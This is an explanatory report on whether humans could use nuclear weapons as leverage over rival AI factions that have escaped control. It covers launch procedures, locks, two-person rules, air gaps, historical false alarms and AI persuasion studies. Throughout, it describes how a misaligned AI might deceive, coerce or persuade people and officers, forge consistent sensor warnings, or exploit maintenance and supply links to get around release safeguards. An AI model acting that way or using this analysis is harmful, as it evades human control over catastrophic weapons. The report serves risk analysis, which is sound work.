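# Human-controlled nuclear weapons as leverage between rival AI factions

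## Rival AI factions and the weapons humans still hold

One hypothetical question in the study of AI risk is whether people could use nuclear weapons as leverage between rival AI factions. In this scenario, advanced AI systems have escaped human control and are fighting each other, while humans still hold the world's nuclear arsenals. A *misaligned AI* is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An *AI faction* is one AI system, or a group of copies and allied systems, acting as one side in a conflict. *Leverage* is the ability to get better terms from another party because of what one can do to it or for it.

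In the basic case, two misaligned factions have conflicting goals, if only because both need the same chips, electricity and data centres, and neither can be sure of winning. That uncertainty gives a third party leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faction A has a 50 per cent chance of victory and that humans could raise it to 60 per cent by wrecking data centres on which faction B relies. Human help is then worth a tenth of whatever victory is worth to A. If A already had a 99 per cent chance, the same help could add one point at most, and A would offer little in return. A threat to destroy something A needs could still influence it, because A would bear the loss directly.

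The case also depends on the factions continuing to fight. Two AI systems may exchange proposals far faster than people can follow, and perhaps inspect each other's code for signs of bad faith, so they might reach terms before any government took part. Humans would then have little to offer either side, though they could still threaten both. The fictional timeline in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) ends with the AIs negotiating a settlement among themselves.

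### Why a faction would have to reckon with people

AI systems run on chips in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repair, and people still do most of the work of providing these. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power plants that supply it.

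In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. To keep running, the systems would have to direct robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace power plants and data centres. More efficient code would allow some growth on existing hardware, but further growth would require them to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Cotra thinks AI systems might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

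In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate when AI could do without humans. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median guess is 50 years, and he leaves a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He says machines spread slowly in the physical world. Sidewalk delivery robots, for example, seemed to work well six years ago but are still not everywhere. He also doubts that the necessary knowledge exists in written form. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a profit motive to train AI on that know-how, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Both views are informed guesses, and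 the gap between them reflects how little anyone knows about the timing.

They also disagree about how many people a nearly automated economy would need. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough. Lee expects far more, at one point saying tens of millions, because the remaining jobs would be spread around the world. If robots at a mine in Chile cannot do one per cent of the work, a person has to be there to do it.

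Dependence on labour gives people less power than these figures suggest. A faction needs only enough workers, not the consent of mankind, and it could pay, deceive or coerce them. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks. Her definition is also demanding, since it requires indefinite growth. A faction fighting a war of a few months could run on the chips, spare parts and fuel already available, and a refusal to work would take effect slowly even if millions of people organised one. Armed forces, which people still crew, can act faster. A government could use them to seize a data centre, cut its power lines or bomb it with conventional weapons, provided that its own communications and logistics software still worked.

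### What sets nuclear weapons apart

Nuclear weapons let far fewer people cause far more destruction. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, lists the W76-1 as the most numerous warhead on American submarines. Its yield is 90 kilotons, equivalent to 90,000 tonnes of TNT and roughly six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

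The second difference is that a capable AI might break into many of the connected computers on which modern armed forces rely, but states have built special barriers around nuclear *release*, the authenticated order and later steps that allow people to use a weapon. The barriers include coded locks on the weapons and rules against anyone acting alone. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people and systems that warn of an attack, decide on a response and pass on the orders.

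Much of the American NC3 system is old, and its age offers some protection against intruders trained on modern networks. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, describing a system "built 50 years ago through different kind of pathways". He thought it was resilient but admitted he could not effectively explain why.

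That oddness is disappearing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Strategic Command is working to replace hardwired point-to-point links with a network that uses the Internet Protocol, as the ordinary internet does. A closed network can use this protocol without connecting to the public internet, so the change does not put missiles online, but it does make the system more like those that hackers already understand. Kristensen and Korda report that machine learning already contributes to many NC3 systems. They say analysts assume it mostly does support work, such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, and is not used for launch authority or targeting, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking this.

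Some governments also store their warheads physically apart from the missiles that would carry them. This prevents hackers from firing the warheads but also slows any launch by their owners.

### Nine arsenals and nine governments

Kristensen and Korda's latest estimates, for January 2026, distinguish deployed warheads, which sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces, from stored ones. Stored warheads are in central depots, and crews would have to prepare them for use, for instance by installing components and loading them onto launchers. Deployed and stored warheads together make up a country's military stockpile. Retired warheads await dismantlement. A dash marks a figure that is zero, negligible or unavailable.

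| Country | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
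| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads. The figure for deployed American warheads includes some 100 to 120 bombs at air bases in Europe, which remain in US custody. Custody means physical possession, which does not by itself bring the ability to release a weapon. China keeps the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, and the figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads rests partly on private remarks by US officials.

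*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) now gives figures for 2026 and reaches the same world total as the SIPRI chapter. It lists no Indian warheads as deployed, while SIPRI lists 12, and it notes that Pakistan probably has no warheads mounted on missiles. The same analysts work on both tables, so the matching totals are not independent confirmation. The American estimate is the most reliable because the US government declassified a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. Some other estimates are becoming less certain because Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021 and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same.

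In this scenario, "humans" therefore means nine governments with no common command and little trust in one another. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the public lost its main source of official data on them. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes how some of the nine lack strategic dialogue or even direct communication with one another. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, said that China had probably loaded more than 100 new missile silos and was probably pursuing weapons with yields under 10 kilotons.

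This distrust affects any dealings with an AI faction. Every data centre is on some state's territory. If a faction ran mainly on machines in China, an American nuclear strike on it would also be an attack on China, and Beijing would have very little time to decide how to respond. A faction could also approach one government alone and offer it an advantage over the other eight nuclear-armed states. Korda, in SIPRI's announcement, warns that leaders in authoritarian systems may not receive accurate data in a nuclear crisis, and a faction able to tamper with information could make that worse. The division does help people in one way, because a faction that learned to block or imitate one country's release procedures would still face the other countries, though not all of them have missiles that reach across the world.

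### Deterring, threatening and offering

A government could put its weapons to three uses in such a conflict, and they call for different things from the other side.

*Deterrence* means preventing an action by threatening harm if it is taken. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026) describes the usual military version, in which any aggressor faces unacceptable harm in retaliation, and adds that this strategy depends on a credible guarantee that the forces can strike under any circumstances. For example, a government could deter a faction from shutting down the national power grid by announcing that it would destroy the faction's main data centres in response.

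*Threatening*, in the narrower sense that distinguishes it from deterrence, means demanding that the other party do something, or stop something it is already doing, and promising harm if it refuses. For example, an ultimatum might give a faction one day to give up the water and hospital networks it has seized or lose the same data centres. A deterred faction only has to leave the grid alone, and nobody can tell whether it ever meant to attack. To comply with the ultimatum, the faction must hand back something it holds, and somebody has to check that it has done so.

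*Offering* means promising to use the weapons, or to hold them back, for one party's benefit in return for something. A government might promise faction A that it would strike faction B's data centres if B attacked A's, on condition that A kept the food supply running. The bargain works only if A believes that the government will keep its promise and the government believes that A will keep the food supply running after the danger has passed.

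Of the three, only an offer of this kind needs a second faction, but a rival also strengthens the other two. A lone AI might rebuild after losing a data centre, while a faction at war could be defeated before it finished rebuilding.

### The questions in order

No AI faction has fought another for control, and no government is known to have aimed a nuclear threat at an AI system, so all the evidence is indirect. Published procedures describe how nuclear release should work, but not how well it would hold up against an AI trying to defeat it. Cold War crises and the break-up of the Soviet Union provide real cases of nuclear bargaining and of states with weapons on their soil that they could not launch, but every party to them was human. Physics and past tests give fairly solid estimates of what a warhead destroys, but not of how much an AI faction would mind the damage. Researchers can use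 bargaining theory to work out what follows if the parties have certain aims and beliefs. They have also put language models in the place of national leaders in simulated crises and recorded their choices, which may or may not carry over to a system with more at stake. Imagined scenarios are useful mainly for finding steps that a general argument skips.

Anyone judging the leverage has to answer the following questions, roughly in this order, because a "no" to an early one makes many of the later ones irrelevant.

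1. Can only humans release the weapons? If a faction could launch them, or forge an order that crews would obey, they would add to its own strength.
2. Could humans still use them in a conflict with an AI? Leaders would need warnings they could believe and a working line to the crews, possibly while a faction was attacking both.
3. What would nuclear strikes cost an AI faction? The answer depends on which machines, power supplies and workers it needs, where they are, and how many copies of itself it has elsewhere.
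4. Would the threat of those strikes deter it? People would suffer from the explosions too, and a faction might doubt that any government would go through with them.
5. Do simulated crises support that judgement or count against it?
6. What could humans offer one faction against the other, and would either side have reason to trust the bargain?
7. Would automating nuclear command take the weapons out of human hands? Governments have a motive to automate, since faster warning and communication would help their leaders act in time, but every new connection may also give an AI faction a way in.

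## Checking that only humans can release the weapons

Nuclear weapons give people leverage over an AI faction only if the faction cannot fire them itself. Checking this requires separating authority, the legal right to order a launch, from ability, the physical means to carry one out. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, observe that in most if not all nuclear-armed states the people with the authority rank far above the people with the ability. A president can order a strike, but officers must fire the missile, and codes, keys and rules exist to keep those officers from acting on their own. An AI faction has no authority, so the question is whether it could gain the ability, directly or through people who already have it.

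### From the president to the crew

The United States has released more about its nuclear decision-making than any other nuclear power (Wellerstein 2019, *NC3 Decision Making*), so its launch process is the one outsiders can follow most closely.

Only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons, a rule known as sole authority. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the rule to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Harry Truman halted further atomic attacks that day, and the army's chief of staff told the head of the bomb project that using the next bomb would require the president's express authority. The National Security Council made the rule official policy in 1948. The Congressional Research Service derives the power from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Wellerstein thinks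 appeals to the Constitution are a distraction and notes that no American statute specifies who may order nuclear use. The dispute has little practical effect, because nobody denies that the president can give the order, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule it.

The process starts when the military warns the president of an apparent attack, or when the president contacts the military without such a warning. Officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon then run a decision conference, in which the head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options. A military aide always stays near the president with a book of prepared strikes. The president may choose one of these or ask Strategic Command to draft another. Advisers can object but cannot veto the president's choice. At this stage the president has full legal authority to order a launch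 but cannot physically carry it out.

Next the president has to prove who he is. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how a duty officer reads out a sequence of letters and the president gives the matching response from a laminated card, the "biscuit". The card identifies the president and does not unlock any weapon.

Officers at the command centre then turn the decision into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long. According to Knight-Boyle, it contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. The officers could send it within a minute of the president's decision. They have no authority to start a launch, but they are best placed to stop one. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president unexpectedly asked for a nuclear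 strike, he would first want to know why. Military officers must refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. An order to strike an AI faction's data centres might well come when no missiles were in the air, which would leave time for such questions.

The crews who receive the message know almost nothing about the reasons for it. They open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, they treat the order as genuine. Knight-Boyle argues that the crews have no basis for judging whether the order is lawful and have to trust that their superiors have done so.

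At a missile base, a crew of two officers in an underground control centre enters the unlocking code from the message, which makes the missiles ready to accept a launch command. In Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an official Air Force account, a code specialist compares this step to cocking a pistol. The officers must then turn a key and three switches at the same moment, which counts as one vote to launch. Five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough, so four officers could launch the missiles even if the other six refused. This arrangement prevents a single crew from launching alone or blocking a valid order. The missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the message.

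On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer take a firing key from a safe. The captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer are reportedly all needed for a launch. They could be ready to fire in about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile after launch.

The procedure divides the ability to launch among people in different places. The president can prove his identity to order a launch, but the crews hold the missiles and receive the unlocking codes only when an order arrives. A faction outside this chain would still need valid codes and several officers willing to act on them, even if it controlled every public computer network.

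### From combination locks to self-disabling weapons

The earliest American weapons had no locks, so anyone who had one could use it. Truman therefore kept them in the custody of a civilian agency, and told his defence secretary in 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Civilian custody became impractical once the United States stationed weapons with its allies in Europe. American inspectors found aircraft ready to take off with live nuclear weapons aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpit. At one airfield the only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

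After reading the report on these visits, President Kennedy halted the transfer of weapons to NATO allies, and engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, rushed to develop the permissive action link (PAL), a lock in or on a weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. It was originally called the "Prescribed Action Link", but officials chose a softer word in the hope of appeasing the armed forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The military later accepted the locks, partly because they let commanders spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy or capture, without losing control over their use.

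In *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a history he edited with Peter Stein, Feaver (1987) describes how the locks developed. The first was a three-digit combination lock. A later version had four digits, so that two people could each know half of the combination. The next locks were electromechanical switches that crews operated with a portable device or, for some bombs, from the cockpit. The most advanced types in the book take codes of six or twelve digits and limit the number of attempts.

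In 1961, engineers at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and began designing a weapon that would become useless if anyone tampered with its lock. By 1964 they had shown that the approach worked. After too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock, such a weapon has to go back to the factory for reassembly. According to Stein and Feaver's history, experts believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate one without the code.

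This judgement is almost forty years old and applied only to the newest types. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, is also more cautious, defining "use control" as measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. But the code would not be an AI faction's only obstacle, because the faction would also need people or robots to get past the guards and reach the weapon.

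PALs do not protect silo-based and submarine-launched warheads once they are on their missiles because, as Blair and colleagues explain, technicians unlock the PALs before fitting the warheads. Separate code systems then block the launch, and bombers have their own equivalent. The Department of Defense adds a second chain of command for the American bombs in Europe. The American unit guarding a bomb hands it to an allied aircrew only after receiving valid orders from both NATO and American commanders.

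### Always and never

A nuclear-armed state wants its weapons to work whenever its legitimate leader orders their use and never to work otherwise. Peter Feaver called the conflict between these two goals the always/never dilemma. Each extra lock or signature makes unauthorised use less likely but adds something that could fail when a real order comes. An enemy who believed the locks would prevent retaliation might be more willing to attack.

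American presidents have at times accepted looser control to ensure that nuclear weapons could always be used when needed. In 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach him. According to Knight-Boyle, standing orders from 1957 to 1968 also provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Johnson's advisers persuaded him to revise those orders. The last formal delegation of this kind, which concerned the air defence of North America, appears to have ended in 1992.

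Submarines had the fewest physical controls on launching. A submarine on patrol is hard to reach by radio, so a crew that needed a code from shore might never receive it if an attack destroyed the transmitters. The navy also had less reason to worry about theft, because no foreign troops had custody of its weapons. American submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without outside permission until 1997, when the Department of Defense finished installing a coded control device on the fleet, though they had no authority to do so. Until then, the main barrier was a procedure that required much of the crew to take part.

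Controls may also loosen after an initial strike. When a president orders a limited attack, the crews receive a selective code that works only for particular missiles and targets. Blair and colleagues argue that a president worried about losing contact would have good reason to send more codes in advance, perhaps including a universal one that unlocks every missile. The crews and command centres could then launch further strikes without going back to the president. How a president would actually behave is conjecture, but resetting the codes is known to take about a day at a missile base and longer for submarines, some of which might need weeks to return to port. A government that destroyed one data centre to show it was serious could thus weaken human control over the rest of its arsenal when it most needed that control.

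### The dispute over eight zeros

The best-known example of "always" taking priority over "never" concerns the Minuteman, the American silo-based missile. Bruce Blair, who according to the National Park Service served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the missiles' unlocking code to eight zeros. In his account, the Air Force worried more about delays to an ordered launch than about an unauthorised one. When the story spread in the press a decade later, a congressional committee asked whether it was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that nobody had ever used that code to enable a Minuteman missile.

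Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 Minuteman manual instructed crews to leave the eight code wheels at zero under normal conditions, and its launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The checklist in a 1978 manual included that step. According to a declassified history by Strategic Air Command, the forerunner of Strategic Command, the change was made because the command wanted to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty, so it had to stop crews from being able to launch on their own. It removed the code from the control centres and arranged to send it in the launch order instead.

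Blair chose the passages he quoted and was a long-standing critic of the Air Force, but the documents support his main point that before 1977 the crews needed no code from outside. Blair and the Air Force may partly disagree about words, since the Air Force could hold that a row of zeros left permanently on a panel is not a code. Nobody could start a war just by dialling the zeros, because a launch still needed keys, safes and a verified order, as HuffPost noted from information supplied by the National Museum of the US Air Force.

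The lock was thus in place for about fifteen years without blocking anything, and the public learned this decades later. Outsiders cannot test today's locks either, and for most other nuclear-armed states they do not even have manuals.

### What two people can prevent

Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or carry out a critical step without a second person. Lewis and Tertrais describe several versions. In some, two people must act at the same moment, or each knows half a code. In others, an independent controller must stand beside the person giving the order, or the launcher and the warhead need separate orders through separate chains of command.

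The two-person rule protects against one person who is disloyal, confused, bribed or under threat. It depends on the two people being independent of each other, so it fails if they agree to break the rules or both believe the same false information. The Air Force therefore also screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons for mental, physical and personal problems. Wiese quotes the manager of one such screening programme, who concedes that its members face the same temptations as everyone else.

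People also neglect the rule when the work is dull. Blair recalled that launch crews slept on duty long before the Air Force allowed it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 2008 three officers at Minot, a missile base in North Dakota, fell asleep in a rest area while in possession of launch code devices. The Air Force removed all three from missile duty and sanctioned six other officers.

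To get around the rule, an AI faction would have to win over or deceive several people in the right posts at about the same time, without any of them reporting it. Human intelligence services would find that very hard. An AI that could study thousands of people at once and talk convincingly with each of them might do better, but it would still need a way to reach them. Missile crews on duty are underground and submarine crews are at sea, so their superiors and families may be easier to contact.

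A genuine but mistaken order is the harder case. If a faction falsely convinced a president that an attack was under way, he would use his own card, the command centre would send valid codes, and the crews would be right to obey. Every safeguard would work as intended, and people would still have released the weapons for the faction's purposes.

### What an air gap can prevent

An air gap physically separates a computer system from outside networks, so no intruder, however skilled, can reach it over the internet. Wiese quotes an officer who says that the Minuteman complex is "off the grid" and that nobody could hack into it. The code specialists say the system's age gives it "protection through antiquity". These are the Air Force's own assurances, and the first comes with the qualification that the complex does not connect to outside computers "in most situations".

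No military system can be completely isolated, because people have to maintain it and it has to receive information. The following points of contact remain:

- Maintenance. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that teams change the Minuteman launch codes every year by visiting the launch sites, which can take up to 20 hours at each one. Extra guards go with them, because a site is more exposed while it is open.
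- Supply. Somebody manufactures the spare parts, test equipment and replacement software. An air gap does nothing to ensure that they are sound when they arrive.
- Incoming orders. Crews have to receive launch messages from outside. The Air Force can also set Minuteman missiles to accept radio commands from an aircraft, in case the underground crews are dead or compromised.
- Sensor data. Warnings come from satellites and radars far from the silos. If these data were false, the president could make a bad decision even though no intruder had touched the missiles.

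An air gap does not prevent ordinary breakdowns either. In 2010 a fault disrupted communications between five control centres in Wyoming and their 50 missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed it to an apparent mechanical failure, which crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate.

The separation is now changing. Until 2019 the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks, a format from the 1970s, in a computer system that passes messages to the nuclear forces. It then replaced them with solid-state storage. New storage does not by itself connect a computer to anything, but each such replacement removes some of the protection that came from the system's age. The planned move to the Internet Protocol would remove more of it.

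These projects are part of a much larger programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American NC3 has an estimated 250 or so separate systems, which will cost an estimated $154 billion to maintain and modernise between 2025 and 2034. Defence officials have discussed linking nuclear and conventional command systems more closely, and they want to use more commercial technology. Both changes would add outside suppliers and connections. Congress has responded by requiring a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattacks, and in 2021 it ordered an independent review of the safeguards against unauthorised use.

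Knight-Boyle concludes that the old system was largely invulnerable to cyberattack because it had no internet connection, and that modernisation will make it more vulnerable. Lewis and Tertrais are less certain, since better encryption may strengthen control even as new equipment creates openings. The old machines cannot safely stay in use for ever, because parts wear out and fewer people know how to repair them. The air gap will therefore probably offer less protection against an AI faction in ten years than it does today, unless engineers are as careful with the new links as they were with the old ones.

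### The other arsenals

An AI faction that could launch any one country's weapons would no longer depend on people for nuclear force, so the least protected of the nine arsenals matters more than the best documented one.

Lewis and Tertrais compared all nine nuclear-armed states and found no common model. France and Russia are most like the United States, with a president who can decide alone. Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel have parliamentary or similar systems in which leaders expect to decide together, even where the prime minister could legally act alone. Scholars used to regard China's system as collective too, but it may have changed under Xi Jinping. Unlike the United States, many countries give the defence minister or the head of the military staff an important role in ordering a launch. All the nuclear-armed states except North Korea, about which little is known, claim to use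 some form of two-person rule.

Britain relies more on its sailors than the United States does. Its whole arsenal is on submarines, and their crews do not need a code from shore to fire. The safeguards are discipline, a firing procedure divided among several officers, and sealed instructions from the prime minister. Because there is no code to withhold, a British launch is hard to block remotely, but the crew could also physically launch without authority, as American crews could until 1997. The public record is too thin to say confidently whether French, Russian, Chinese and Indian submarine crews could do the same.

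Russia clearly has codes for at least some forces, since Moscow held the codes needed to release the Soviet missiles left in Ukraine after 1991. Lewis and Tertrais add that even with Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation, someone has to switch it on and a person still takes part in the decision.

China, India and Pakistan have traditionally relied on storing warheads apart from their missiles, which an AI faction would find harder to overcome than a password. China is now giving up some of that separation. It is loading its new silos and, according to Gebara, moving towards launching on warning, which means firing before enemy warheads land. That requires warheads on missiles and a fast chain of command. Codes would then have to replace physical separation, and outsiders know little about those codes.

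India faces a similar change at sea, because a submarine cannot retaliate if its warheads are ashore. Pakistani officials have said their weapons also have coded locks, but no independent expert has been able to confirm this.

The evidence on American weapons supports a fairly firm conclusion that a faction could not launch them by computer intrusion alone and would have to work through people. The same is plausible for the other eight arsenals, mainly because people still take part at several points in each launch chain, but there is much less evidence for it.

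The table lists controls that officials or scholars have described in public. A country missing from a row may still have the control.

| Control | What it blocks | Arsenals with public evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Arming a stolen or seized weapon without the code | United States, though not on warheads already fitted to silo or submarine missiles; Pakistan claims coded locks |
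| Anti-tamper and disabling devices | Making use of a weapon after forcing its lock | United States, on some types |
| Launch code from outside the crew | A launch by the crew on its own initiative | United States, for silo missiles since 1977 and submarines since 1997; Russia, at least for the missiles once based in Ukraine; absent on British submarines |
| Authentication of the order | Obedience to an order from someone without authority | United States, in detail; other states in outline |
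| Two-person rule | Action by one disloyal, mistaken or coerced person | United States; Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel claim some form of it |
| Separate storage of warheads | Any launch before people have moved and fitted the warheads | Pakistan; most Chinese and Indian warheads |
| Air gap | Remote intrusion over outside networks | United States, for the Minuteman force in most situations |

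## Checking that humans could still use the weapons in a conflict with an AI

The codes and keys that keep an AI faction from launching nuclear weapons do not guarantee that people could use the weapons. A faction could deceive the leaders, cut them off from the crews, or find and destroy the weapons.

### False alarms that people caught

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a massive incoming Soviet strike. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. He was about to call President Carter when he learned that the warning was false.

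The armed forces had already reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the airborne command post from which the president was supposed to run a war took off without him. Six minutes later the satellites had still detected no missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. Officers had been sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and staff at the radar sites told them they could see nothing.

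Accounts of what caused the false alarm differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes it to a technician who loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a working NORAD computer. The National Security Archive points to routine testing of an overworked computer system. The news agency UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's commander later said the exact failure could not be replicated.

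On 3 June 1980 the warning screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*, a page on a website that collects government records. The changing numbers made the operators suspicious, and the cause was a faulty computer chip. Three days later the computers produced almost the same data again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, records that officials handled this alarm without a threat assessment conference, although some bomber crews rushed to their aircraft and started the engines.

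In a memorandum that Time has described, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, later admitted to Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might produce misleading signs of attack "from time to time". He promised that nobody would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer information.

The best-known false alarm happened on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at the Soviet command centre for Oko, a satellite system that watched for American launches. Oko reported five missiles, which would have landed about 23 minutes later had they been real. Tension was high because, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov's orders were to pass such warnings up the chain of command.

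Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He told the Washington Post, in an account held by the National Security Archive, that people do not start a war with only five missiles. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he also distrusted the newly installed system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. A satellite had caused the false alarm.

Petrov may not deserve sole credit for preventing a nuclear war, though popular accounts often give it to him. A 2013 Daily Kos blog post, *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago*, states that an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff because the system had reported several missiles at once. If so, senior officers knew of the warning whatever Petrov did, and they too would have had to believe it before anyone fired.

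All these errors were accidents, and an accident seldom fools every instrument in the same way. A faction trying to deceive a government would try to avoid the signs that revealed the errors in these cases. It would want to show a believable number of missiles, at a moment when leaders already expected an attack, and to have several separate sources agree. Agreement would be the hardest part to arrange, because satellites look for the heat of a launch while radars track objects in flight, and the two report through different equipment. Brown's promise would help little against such a deception, since a consistent false picture would not look ambiguous.

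Leaders who knew that an AI could forge warnings might also make the opposite mistake and stop believing true ones. A faction could then attack the power grid while its rival took the blame, and two factions at war would each have a reason to accuse the other. To punish the right one, a government would have to know whose software had done the damage and which buildings it was running in. It would usually have more time than Petrov did, and could send people to look.

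### What the persuasion experiments measured

A faction could influence the people who interpret the sensors instead of tampering with the sensors themselves. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well recent models persuade people. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, registered its plans in advance and ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

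In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
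|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

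Unrestricted models wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. Persuasion closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation, which was about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one. Participants rarely noticed which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as much as true ones.

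The fourth experiment tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 per cent.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the researchers contacted the participants again. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

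The fading of the effect would matter little in a crisis, because a leader would have to stay persuaded only until the order went out. The leader would also have less time to check claims than participants on a survey website did. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

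Other differences suggest that leaders would be harder to persuade than the participants were. Participants talked alone with a stranger, while a president has advisers he has known for years who can object. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than ordering a nuclear strike. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the subject well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive system still has to reach its target, and that identity checks restrict access to many channels.

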